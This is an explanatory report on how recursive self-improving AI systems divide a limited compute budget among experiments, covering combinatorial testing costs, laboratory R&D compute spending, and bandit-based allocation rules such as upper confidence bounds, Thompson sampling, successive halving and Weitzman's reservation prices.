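# How self-improving AI systems divide limited compute among experiments

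## What is a self-improvement loop with a limited budget?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system's gains in ability help improve it further. In practice, this is a loop of trial and error. Some part of the system proposes a change, a test shows whether it helps, and the system keeps or drops it. Every test uses computing power, so a system that can propose more changes than it has the computing power to test must choose among them, and its choices affect how it develops.

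### The loop

The *improver* is the part of the system that proposes changes and picks which ones to test. It may be a language model, a program built around one, or a whole research laboratory. A *candidate* is a proposed change that the system has not yet adopted, and an *experiment* is any paid test of a candidate. One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The improver looks at how the current version performs, usually at its failures, and writes a candidate.
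2. The system runs an experiment on the candidate, for instance by giving the changed version a set of programming problems.
3. The system keeps the candidate or discards it, depending on the result.
4. A version that the system has kept proposes the next change.

One example is the Self-Improving Coding Agent, a program that edits its own Python code. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the system scores its versions on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) and picks the best one to make the next improvement. One sub-agent then reads the archive of earlier versions and suggests a change, another writes the code, and an independent check follows.

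The last step in the list makes the loop recursive. An engineer who tunes a program with an outside tool also proposes, tests and keeps changes, but the tool itself does not improve.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes the loop for coding agents in formal notation. A parent agent *a* produces a child *a′* by the step *a′* ← Φ(*a*, *E*), where Φ is the self-modification process and *E* is a stored set of the parent's past attempts and their results. An agent's worth is *U*(*a*) = 𝔼[*r*(*a*, *τ*)], where *r* is 1 if the agent solves task *τ* and 0 if it fails, and the average is over all the tasks that might come up. Nobody can observe *U* directly, but running the agent on some tasks gives an estimate. Running it on more tasks improves the estimate but uses more of the budget.

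The scheme also has a gap, because *U* measures how well an agent solves tasks, while the loop needs agents that are good at improving agents. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by choosing coding as the task, since an agent that edits its own code is doing a coding task. The paper explicitly assumes that a higher coding score means a better self-improver, which is reasonable, though the score alone can't confirm it.

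### What the loop can change

The easiest thing to change is the *scaffold*, meaning the prompts, tools and control code that turn a language model into an agent. A candidate is then an edit to some files, and an experiment is a run of the edited agent on test problems. The underlying model stays frozen. Zhang and colleagues work at this level. Their agents gave themselves finer editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a problem before choosing one. The researchers write that such agents could in principle also rewrite the scripts that train the model, but they left this for later because training takes so much computation.

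Changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, takes more compute because each experiment includes a training run as well as a test. A candidate might be a new training method or a new batch of data. In one common form, the model writes out worked solutions, filters them for correctness and trains on those that pass. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) lists this among the ways systems make lasting updates to themselves, and warns that repeated training on self-generated data can also preserve errors or degrade performance.

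A self-improvement loop can also improve a laboratory's whole research process, with people, AI agents, automated tests and machines together making the improvements. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that such a process can be recursive without any single AI rewriting itself, so long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. It adds that a change to one component does not necessarily improve the system's general research ability. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the loop at this level and includes a delay between a gain in capability and the faster research that results. A laboratory may wait months for a new model to reach its researchers, whereas a scaffold edit can take effect with the very next candidate.

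Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the most detailed inside account of such a loop. *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, while people were still better at choosing which problems to work on. Both claims come from Anthropic and concern its own product. Favaro and Clark also write that running an experiment now takes almost no human time but still uses compute, which shifts attention to which experiments are worth running.

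The research is spread across all of these. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, sorted 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 by what the system improves. They put 393 under behaviour during deployment, which covers scaffolds (they call them harnesses), 340 under training and 139 under automated research. Another 318 concern the evaluator, which decides whether one version is better than another. The deployment group includes many systems that only revise an answer before giving it. Later rounds can't build on such a revision because it is lost when the task ends, whereas a change to the scaffold remains.

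### How to count the budget

The usual unit of budget for scaffolds is the *test evaluation*, one attempt by one agent at one test problem. In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) gave every method in their comparison exactly 9,280 evaluations per run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, and 8,496 on HumanEval+, a set of shorter coding problems. Without such a *matched budget*, it is hard to tell whether a method did better because it chose better or because it had a larger budget. The match is only partial, because one of their methods drafts eight edits for every one that it tests during the search, and the evaluation count leaves out the compute used for drafting.

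Tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, do capture that part, because model providers bill by them. For training runs the natural unit is the GPU-hour, one hour on one of the graphics processors that do most AI computation. Dollars put everything on a single scale, but the amount depends on the provider's prices that year.

The unit used to measure a budget matters because the same number of test evaluations can cost very different amounts of money. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a single run of their system on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source software, took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench problems cost about $350, roughly seventy times the $5 or so it cost to test one on 60 Polyglot problems with a cheaper model.

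Laboratory budgets are harder to determine. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) separate three uses of computing power. *Experimental compute* tests candidates, inference compute runs the AI systems that do the research, and training compute produces the final model. A laboratory can often move chips from one use to another, so an hour of experiments may take the place of an hour of AI research labour. Outsiders mostly can't see how laboratories divide their compute. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the RAND research institute, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no systematic reporting by leading laboratories of how much compute goes to experiments that AI systems direct.

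Developers sometimes publish what a single project cost. Anthropic describes one in which agents proposed and ran their own experiments on an open problem in AI safety, using a total of 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. But controlled comparisons of how to divide a budget come mainly from scaffold systems, where a run takes little enough compute to repeat.

### Ten units and five candidates

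Suppose an improver has ten units of budget and five candidates, and a full test of one candidate takes four units. Testing all five fully would take twenty units. The improver can fully test two candidates and have two units left over. It can spend two units on each candidate and leave all five tests half finished. Or it can spend one unit on each and put the other five into the candidates that seem most promising, though the early results may be misleading.

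Suppose the improver properly tests A first, and A raises the system's score by three points. Six units remain, enough for one more proper test. The improver could test a refinement of A, which it predicts will add one more point. This is *exploitation*, which means using compute on the option that looks best on present evidence. Or it could test B, for which it has very little data. This is *exploration*, which means using compute on an option whose value is uncertain, to learn about it.

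Suppose B has a one in five chance of adding ten points, and the improver drops it if it fails, losing only the compute used for the test. Testing B is then worth two points on average. The *opportunity cost* of a decision is the value of the best use of the budget that it rules out. Refining A therefore has an opportunity cost of two points and an expected return of one, so the improver does better to explore, even though B will probably fail. If B's chance were one in twenty, testing it would be worth half a point on average, and refining A would be the better choice.

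The arithmetic is easy only because the example gives the odds. A real self-improving system has to guess them or use part of its budget to find them out.

Darzi and colleagues' experiment involves the same tradeoff at full scale. One of their methods first builds a predictor of which edits will help, so that it can rank edits before testing them. On Polyglot, building the predictor uses 7,680 of the 9,280 evaluations. The rest are enough to test 24 candidates in the search itself, compared with 144 for a method with no predictor. Using the predictor therefore means giving up whatever testing the other 120 candidates would have revealed.

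### From proofs to tests

The idea that machines might improve machines is older than any system that could try it. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. He predicted that after the first, such machines would design all the later ones. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote the argument in full in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*.

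The weak point in the passage is the word "unquestionably." Knowing that a machine can design a better successor doesn't tell us how much compute it will take to find each further improvement, and the passage ignores the compute needed to test a design. Cunningham and colleagues make the related objection that the explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short.

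Nearly four decades later, Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) described a self-improving program in full mathematical detail. A Gödel machine contains a routine that searches for a rewrite of the machine's own code and a proof that making the rewrite now yields higher utility than leaving the code alone. In Schmidhuber's main example, utility is the expected sum of the rewards the machine will collect over the rest of its life. The calculation accounts for the resources used by computation, including the proof search. Once the machine has such a proof, it carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof search routine.

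Under this rule, "leaving the code alone" includes continuing the search, so a valid proof has to show that making the rewrite now is worth more than waiting for whatever the searcher might find later. This is why Schmidhuber can call an accepted rewrite globally optimal, given the machine's resources and its initial way of searching.

This strong guarantee severely limits which improvements the machine can make. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system that can express arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof, so even a machine with unlimited computation must pass over improvements whose value it cannot prove. Schmidhuber adds that a realistic machine also cannot benefit from improvements whose value it cannot prove within its time and memory limits.

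For systems built on language models, the second limit rules out nearly every change. Zhang and colleagues consider it impossible in practice to prove that a change to such a system will help. In their example, a testing tool sounds useful to any coding agent, but one designed for a particular setup may confuse an agent that works in another. Instead of requiring a proof, they test changes on benchmark problems, and other recent systems do the same.

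The Gödel machine also had a limited budget, since searching for proofs takes time. But a proof settles whether a change is an improvement, whereas later systems rely on tests. A test on 60 problems gives an estimate that may be wrong, and the system can always use more compute to get a better one. *Mendel Gödel Machine* credits the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a system from 2025, with explicitly treating self-improvement as a search under a fixed budget, in which each step either tests an existing version further or creates a new one.

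### What different authors mean by the term

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" seems to have come into use through Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, though Cunningham and colleagues are not sure that he coined it. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects conflicting uses of the phrase and of many related terms. A research note from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, sorts the main senses by how strict they are. Some people use the phrase for any feedback in which a model's capabilities help improve models. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and still others for improvement that needs no humans.

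Favaro and Clark belong to the last group. They use the phrase to mean an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and they say Anthropic has not reached that point. Clark has since distinguished this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, in which laboratories become more productive at a compounding rate.

Chen and colleagues instead reserve the term "open-ended" recursive self-improvement for systems that also change the criteria by which they judge improvement. In nearly all of the 1,250 papers they survey, the system doesn't meet this definition because it improves against fixed criteria set from outside.

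People who disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun may agree on all the facts. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues don't use the phrase as a technical term. They ask instead when AI progress would keep accelerating even if outside inputs, such as human labour, did not grow.

This report uses "self-improvement loop" in a broad sense, close to that of *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026). The AI system helps change itself, the changes last, and the changed system does some of the work of the next round. People may still set the goals or approve the results, and progress may speed up, hold steady or slow down. The narrower senses matter a great deal for forecasting but much less for choosing experiments, because even a fully autonomous system with a fixed stock of chips would have to decide what to run on them.

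## Why can it not test every idea?

A self-improving AI system with a fixed number of chips runs out of compute long before it runs out of ideas to test. Tests can use a lot of compute, but the system couldn't test every idea even if each test used very little, because design choices can be combined and each new yes-or-no choice doubles the number of combinations.

### Counting the combinations

Suppose a program that trains a small language model has twenty independent yes-or-no settings, such as whether to include a normalisation step or whether to reshuffle the data on each pass. Each setting doubles the number of possible versions of the program, so twenty settings give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. If training and scoring each version takes five minutes on one GPU, testing them all takes about 87,000 GPU-hours, or ten GPU-years.

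A company could afford to test every combination of twenty on/off settings. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI computing, puts the usual rental price of an H100, a data-centre GPU made by Nvidia, at about $2 an hour. At that price, the tests would cost around $175,000 for twenty settings, about $180 million for thirty and about $183 billion for forty. Quadrupling the budget would cover only two more settings. These figures assume a model small enough to train in five minutes and settings with only two options, but many real settings are numbers with a wide range of possible values.

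### Testing one choice at a time

The improver can instead run the program once unchanged, then once with each setting switched on alone, and adopt every setting that raises the score. This takes 21 runs and less than two hours.

This works when the effects simply add up. Write *xᵢ* = 1 if setting *i* is on and 0 if it is off. The score is then

score = *b* + Σ *wᵢxᵢ* + Σ *wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ* + …,

where *b* is the score with everything off, *wᵢ* is the effect of setting *i* alone, and *wᵢⱼ* is the extra effect of having *i* and *j* on together. Tests of single settings reveal every *wᵢ* but none of the *wᵢⱼ*.

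An improver that tests each change alone can reject changes that help when combined. Suppose that larger training steps make a model unstable and lower its score by two points, while a stabilising method slows training and lowers the score by one point. The improver would drop both. Together they would raise the score by five points, because the stabiliser makes the larger steps safe. That is eight points better than the sum of their separate effects. Testing changes alone can also overestimate their combined benefit. If two changes fix the same fault and each gains three points alone, adopting both still gains only three.

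Testing all 190 pairs as well brings the total to 211 runs, about 18 hours on one GPU. Adding the 1,140 triples brings it to nearly five days, and interactions among four or more settings would still go undetected. Another approach is to keep each successful change before testing the next, so that each new change is tested together with those already adopted. This catches clashes among them, but it still misses the combination of the stabiliser and the larger steps, because neither gets adopted alone.

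How much this matters depends on how common strong interactions between changes are, and there is little direct evidence on that. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare improvements to apples on a tree, where picking one does not change what the others are worth. They describe this as a simplification of searching a bumpy landscape, and they conjecture that AI agents are good at climbing nearby hills and worse at finding distant ones. Testing one change at a time has the same weakness, because it stops when no single change brings an improvement, even if a distant hill is higher.

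### How many tries a success takes

The best-known count of successful and failed experiments comes from autoresearch, a project that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released in March 2026. He gave an AI agent one H100 GPU and a program for training a small GPT-2-style model. For each change, the agent edited the program, trained the model for about five minutes and checked whether it predicted held-out text better. According to Cunningham and Shetty, the agent tried about 700 changes in roughly two days and found about 20 that worked in combination. These cut the time needed to reach GPT-2's performance by about 11%.

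The agent kept one in 35 of the changes it tried. The 700 runs took about 58 GPU-hours, which would cost about $120 at the rental price above. That works out to about three GPU-hours for each kept change, though nearly all of that compute went to changes the agent dropped. The average kept change contributed an improvement of a little over half a percent.

Karpathy, whom Cunningham and Shetty quote, says that the adjustments are "real" and "stack up", and that he had not found them himself. This suggests the kept changes had mostly separate effects, but some of the other 680 might still have worked in combination. Most of the successes were small adjustments, such as new constants for the optimiser, the procedure that updates the model's weights. Some only changed the random seed, which sets the chance elements of a run, so part of the measured gain may be luck.

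The rate of one in 35 also may not last. In Cunningham and Shetty's model, an agent can reach only a share *λ* of the possible improvements, and the fraction of these still undiscovered shrinks as *e*^(−*rx*), where *x* is spending on the agent and *r* is the rate at which it finds improvements. If the first 700 runs found half of the reachable improvements, the next 700 would find a quarter and the 700 after that an eighth. A stronger agent raises *λ*, which brings new improvements within reach.

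Few other projects allow a similar calculation, because people tend to publish only their successes. The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a GPT-2-level model as fast as possible, has cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 over 77 records. Its public list contains only the records, so nobody can tell from it how many attempts each one took. The list does show that successes vary widely in size. Muon, an optimiser that came out of human research on the contest's code, cut training time by 21% in one step, whereas Cunningham and Shetty describe two contributions from AI systems that saved about 1% each. An improver that tests hundreds of small edits may therefore still miss the change that would help most.

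### What laboratories spend on experiments

At the largest scale, a laboratory can afford only a handful of tests. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At $2 per GPU-hour, such a run costs between about $170 million and $790 million. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, enough to pay for roughly 6 to 29 runs of this size.

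Laboratories therefore do most of their exploring at smaller scales, though how well small tests predict the results of large ones is a separate problem. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much of three companies' R&D compute spending went to final training runs, the ones that produced the models they released. The figures for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, draw on documents they published when they listed their shares in Hong Kong.

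| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest of the money paid for experiments, but also for synthetic training data, basic research and models that the companies never released. Final runs probably made up a larger share of the computation than of the spending, because experiments tend to use GPUs less efficiently, as jobs fail and machines sit idle between them.

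Denain and Wu also ask whether companies behind the frontier can save on experiments by learning from the leaders what works. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but it depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for one video model, and it falls to about 12% without the company's video models. Z.ai's share does not fit the idea. Three companies are too few to settle the question.

The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three dollars on training compute in 2024. "Training" means something different in this ratio than in the estimate that final training runs take a tenth of the total. Press reports put OpenAI's spending at $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years" in the accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes $2 billion of research compute in 2024.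 Since outsiders don't know where OpenAI draws the line between research and training, Epoch combined them into $5 billion of R&D. It estimated the cost of the final runs separately, from the models OpenAI had released, at about $500 million. If both estimates are right, most of the $3 billion labelled "training" went to something other than final runs, possibly including trial runs to prepare for them. The totals are also approximate because the underlying documents date from September 2024 and include projections for the rest of that year.

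The choice of ratio greatly changes how many experiments a laboratory seems able to afford. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, count near-frontier experiments as

*E* = *x* · *K*_res / *K*_tra,

where *K*_res is research compute, *K*_tra is training compute, and *x* is the number of smaller experiments that can replace one at full size. With The Information's ratio and *x* = 1, a laboratory can afford a third of one full-size experiment. With Epoch's estimate, and counting everything outside the final runs as research, it can afford about nine. If runs a thousandth of the size predicted the full result reliably, *x* would be 1,000 and the counts would be about 330 and 9,000. Whitfill and Wu use The Information's ratio for all four laboratories in their data and call the result the coarsest of their variables. Because they take training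 compute from Epoch's records of individual models, Epoch's ratio seems the better match for their formula.

Newer figures are larger but less detailed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference (mostly running its products), with a larger share going to R&D in 2024. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* cites audited accounts showing that OpenAI's total R&D expenses rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft. Zitron thinks the Microsoft payments were mostly for training models, but the published figures don't separate experiments from final training runs.

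Anthropic's IPO filing leaves the same gap. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic treats its compute as a single pool and says customers want more than it has, so an experiment can displace paying work as well as other experiments. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts spending in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion. If the cost of a test stayed the same, fourfold growth would let the company cover two more yes-or-no settings each year, because each setting doubles the number of combinations to test.

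Sarma and colleagues found in October 2026 that compute for AI-directed experiments was not systematically reported, though Anthropic is a partial exception. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes that laboratories publish how they allocate compute. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* gives figures from one week in July, when safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's AI R&D compute and about 12% of the compute for AI-driven R&D. These percentages are safety's share of each total, so they don't show how much compute went to AI-driven R&D overall.

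Outside evaluators with better access can't always publish what they see. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

### Why faster idea generation makes the shortage worse

AI systems can now write candidate ideas much faster than people can, but testing each one still takes compute. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) treats ideas and compute as inputs that limit each other. A laboratory gains little from more ideas if it can't test them, or from more chips if it has run out of ideas.

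Suppose a laboratory can test 50 ideas a week. If its researchers produce 100, it can test half of them. If AI raises that number to 1,000, it can test only one in twenty, and some of the 950 ideas left untested each week are probably very good.

Suppose also that each candidate's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the laboratory could rank candidates perfectly before testing, the best one it left out would be worth about 0.50 on average with 100 candidates and about 0.95 with 1,000. Each test would then use compute that could have gone to a candidate worth nearly twice as much. The candidates it tested would also be better, averaging about 0.97 instead of 0.75. But if it picked at random, the average would stay at 0.5 regardless of the number of candidates. Extra ideas are therefore useful only to the extent that the laboratory can tell good ones from bad ones before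 testing them.

More thinking can also reduce the need for tests. Whitfill and Wu note that researchers might make up for scarce compute by designing or choosing experiments more carefully, but they also give the counterargument that ideas must eventually go through compute-intensive tests. When the researchers are AIs, their thinking also uses chips that could have run experiments.

Other resources can run short before compute does. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. But in the company's scenario of full recursive self-improvement, compute is the only remaining limit on the pace of progress.

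### What parallel machines change

Running tests side by side shortens the wait for results. The million combinations of twenty settings would take less than four days with a thousand GPUs, and five minutes with slightly over a million. The tests would still use ten GPU-years of compute, which would cost about $175,000, because the number of runs and the length of each stay the same. Epoch AI estimates that a laboratory with the equivalent of one million H100s could do dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once, and that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Chips being used for training runs are unavailable for other work.

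Testing in parallel can waste compute, because experiments that start together can't use one another's results. An improver that tests ideas one at a time can drop a whole family of them after the first few fail, but if it tests the family all at once, it spends compute on every member. Whitfill and Wu allow for such losses by raising total research effort to a power *λ* of at most 1 (a different *λ* from the one in the apple-picking model). If *λ* were 0.5, four times the effort would only double the rate of progress. Karpathy's agent could have run its 700 tests in five minutes on 700 GPUs, using the same 58 GPU-hours, but then none of its changes could have built on an earlier one.

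## How should a fixed budget be divided among experiments?

Statisticians have studied how to divide a limited number of tests since the 1930s. Their standard model is the *multi-armed bandit*, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces several machines that pay out at different average rates and can learn those rates only by playing. The best way to play depends on whether the gambler wants to win money along the way or only to find out which machine pays best.

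### Earning while searching, or finding the best

*Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) describes a repeated choice among *K* options. Each test of option *i* gives a random payoff whose average, *μᵢ*, stays the same. For a self-improving coding agent, an option could be one version of the agent and a test could be one programming problem, so *μᵢ* would be that version's true success rate.

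If the goal is to earn as much as possible while searching, the usual measure of failure is *cumulative regret*, the total payoff lost by testing anything other than the best option:

*R* = Σ (*μ*_best − *μ*_tested),

where the sum runs over all the tests. If the goal is to end with the best option, only the final choice counts, and the measure is *simple regret*:

*r* = *μ*_best − *μ*_chosen.

Suppose two versions have true success rates of 60% and 50%, and each gets 50 tests. The cumulative regret is five unsolved problems, whichever version the improver then picks. The simple regret is zero if it picks the better version and 0.1 if it picks the other.

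*Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) illustrates the difference with two kinds of trial. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, every patient on the worse treatment is harmed, so cumulative regret matters. A company comparing face cream formulas cares only about the quality of the one it will sell.

In most self-improvement loops, what matters is mainly the quality of the final choice. Karpathy's autoresearch agent, for example, trained hundreds of small models that nobody needed, and a bad run used as much compute as a good one. Cumulative regret, which adds up the shortfall from every test, suits loops that test changes on live work, such as an assistant that tries out new scaffolds on real customers' requests. Some loops fall in between because each kept version writes the next candidates. A better version early on may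 then lead to better candidates later, so quality during the search matters even when the tested versions do no useful work.

Bubeck and colleagues prove that the stronger a method's guarantee on cumulative regret (the total reward lost during testing), the weaker the guarantee it can give on simple regret (the gap between the best option and the one finally chosen). To keep cumulative regret low over *n* tests, an improver should test each inferior option only a number of times proportional to ln *n*, whereas to make simple regret shrink as fast as possible, it should keep giving every option a fixed share of the tests. This result applies to large budgets. For small and moderate budgets, Bubeck and colleagues found that some methods designed to keep cumulative regret low were also better at finding the best option than an equal split, which keeps testing options that have already done badly.

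### The upper confidence bound

The simplest rule, called greedy, is to always test the option with the highest estimated success rate. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) shows how this rule can get stuck on a poor option. Suppose three options have true success rates of 90%, 80% and 70%, and each starts with an estimate of 50%. If the worst option happens to be tested first and succeeds twice, its estimate rises above 50%, so the greedy rule keeps testing it. Its estimate then settles near 70% while the others stay at 50%, so the rule never tests them.

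Auer and colleagues avoid this by adding a bonus for uncertainty. After testing each option once, the improver always tests the option *j* with the highest value of

*x̄ⱼ* + √(2 ln *n* / *nⱼ*),

where *x̄ⱼ* is the option's average payoff so far, *nⱼ* is the number of times the improver has tested it, and *n* is the number of tests of all options together. The sum is an *upper confidence bound*, a value that the option's true average is very unlikely to exceed. The bonus shrinks as an option gets more tests, and it grows slowly while the improver tests others.

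Suppose version A has solved 56 of 80 problems and version B has solved 10 of 20. A's average is 0.70 and its bonus is 0.34, for a total of 1.04. B's average is 0.50, but its bonus is 0.68, for a total of 1.18, so the improver tests B. If B keeps solving about half of its problems, the improver returns to A after about a dozen more tests.

With this rule, cumulative regret grows only in proportion to ln *n*. Lai and Robbins had shown in 1985 that no rule can achieve slower growth on every problem. On average, the rule tests an option that is worse than the best by Δ at most about 8 ln *n* / Δ² times. This bound is weak at the scale of current self-improving agents. One of Darzi and colleagues' Polyglot runs used 9,280 evaluations, and the bound would allow about 7,300 of them to go to a version ten percentage points worse than the best. A more complicated rule from Auer and colleagues can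 bring the main term close to ln *n* / (2Δ²), or about 460 evaluations in this example. They also tried a variant that adjusts the bonus to how much an option's payoffs vary. It did substantially better than the basic rule in nearly all their experiments, but they could not prove a bound for it.

### Thompson sampling

The oldest rule uses randomness instead of a bonus. Thompson (1933) wrote that *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another* grew out of a general interest in how to plan research. He saw no objection to using even meagre data to guide a decision that must be made before more can be collected.

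In the modern form, the improver keeps a probability distribution over each option's success rate. If it starts by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after *s* successes and *f* failures its belief is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + *s* and 1 + *f*. This is a curve with its average at (1 + *s*) / (2 + *s* + *f*), and it gets narrower with more tests. At each step the improver does three things:

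1. It draws one random success rate from each option's distribution.
2. It tests the option with the highest draw.
3. It adds the result to that option's successes or failures.

In an example from Russo and colleagues, one option has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 tests, a second in 400 of 1,000, and a third in 2 of 5. A greedy improver would test the first forever. An improver that sometimes picks at random would test the second as often as the third, although the second has almost no chance of being best. Thompson sampling picks each option with the probability, given the evidence, that it is the best of the three, which is 0.82 for the first, 0.18 for the third and practically zero for the second.

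In simulations by Russo and colleagues, learning took longer when the rule started from a uniform belief but success was rare. Suppose each option is a family of changes, such as edits to the optimiser, and a success is an edit worth keeping. Karpathy's agent kept about one change in 35, so a better starting belief would be a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 34, whose average is 1/35. An improver that started from the uniform belief would need 33 failures in a row to reach the same belief about a single family.

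### Successive halving

Upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling both try to get good results during the search. A loop that needs only a good final version can use a simpler method, successive halving. *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Karnin, Koren and Somekh, 2013) presents it for searches with a fixed budget, where the improver has a set number of tests and tries to make the best choice it can. The paper also studies searches with a target confidence, such as being 95% sure of the choice, where the improver uses as many tests as it needs.

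The improver gives every candidate a small test, drops the worse half, gives the survivors a longer test, and repeats until one is left. With a budget *B* and *K* candidates at the start, each of the *S* candidates still in the running gets

*B* / (*S* · log₂ *K*)

units in the current round, rounded down. The number of rounds is log₂ *K*, so every round costs the same. With 64 candidates and 384 units, there are six rounds of 64 units:

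| Round | Candidates | Units for each in this round | Units for each so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 32 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 16 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 15 |
| 5 | 4 | 16 | 31 |
| 6 | 2 | 32 | 63 |

An equal split would give every candidate six units. Successive halving gives the last two candidates 63 units each, which allows a much finer comparison between them, but it eliminates 32 candidates after a single unit each. If one unit were one programming problem, a version with a true success rate of 60% would fail it 40% of the time, so the first round would be mostly luck. A unit therefore has to be large enough to be informative, such as a set of ten problems.

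Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, applied successive halving to choosing the settings of a training program. Each unit of budget was a fixed number of training steps, and the score was the partly trained model's error on held-out data. With 64 settings for a program that predicts film ratings, an equal split took two to eight times longer than successive halving to reach a given error. In theory, the advantage grows with the number of candidates. If their final errors are evenly spaced, successive halving can succeed with a budget proportional to 4*K* log₂ *K*, while an equal split may need one proportional to *K*². The equal split's budget would then be about 2.7 times as large for 64 candidates and about 26 times as large for 1,024.

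Successive halving also needs few measurements, which matters when checking a score takes a lot of compute. A related method, successive rejects, drops one option at a time. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes it as nearly optimal for simple regret. But with 100 candidates, it checks about 5,000 scores, compared with about 200 for successive halving. In one of Jamieson and Talwalkar's experiments with 100 settings, the two methods needed similar amounts of training, but successive halving finished more than ten times faster.

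Those experiments used small models, and successive halving can discard a candidate that starts slowly before its advantage shows. As protection against this, Jamieson and Talwalkar prove only that the possible error from successive halving is never much larger than the possible error from an equal split. Without knowledge of how quickly scores settle, no method can guarantee that a discarded candidate was worse.

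An improver that doesn't know its budget in advance can start with a small one and double it each time. In the worst case this uses twice the budget that would have been enough.

### Weitzman's rule

Some experiments settle a question in a single run, but differ in how much compute they need and how much they could gain. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, models this kind of choice as Pandora facing a set of closed boxes, each containing a prize. She knows the odds for each box, and the prizes are independent of one another. She pays a known fee to open a box and see its prize, and she may stop at any time and keep the best prize she has found.

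Weitzman gives each box a *reservation price* *z*. If there is no delay before the result, *z* is the solution of

*c* = 𝔼[max(*X* − *z*, 0)],

where *c* is the cost of the test and *X* is the uncertain payoff. The right-hand side is the expected amount by which the payoff exceeds *z*, counting any shortfall as zero. An improver that already had a payoff of *z* in hand would be indifferent about running the test. The rule is to test the option with the highest *z* first, and to stop once the best payoff found is higher than the *z* of every untested option.

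For an option that pays *R* with probability *p* and otherwise nothing, the equation becomes *c* = *p*(*R* − *z*), so *z* = *R* − *c*/*p*. Take two options that each cost 1 to test:

- A 50% chance of 10 gives *z* = 10 − 1/0.5 = 8.
- A 10% chance of 50 gives *z* = 50 − 1/0.1 = 40.

Both options have an expected payoff of 5, but the improver should test the riskier one first. If it succeeds, the second test is unnecessary. If it fails, the improver has lost only the compute for one test and can still try the safer option. If the improver starts with the safer option, even a success leaves it with only 10, and the risky test is worth running until the improver has 40. After subtracting the compute used for tests, starting with the risky option is worth 7.6 on average and starting with the safe one is worth 7.5, because starting with the risky option gives a 10% chance of skipping the second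 test.

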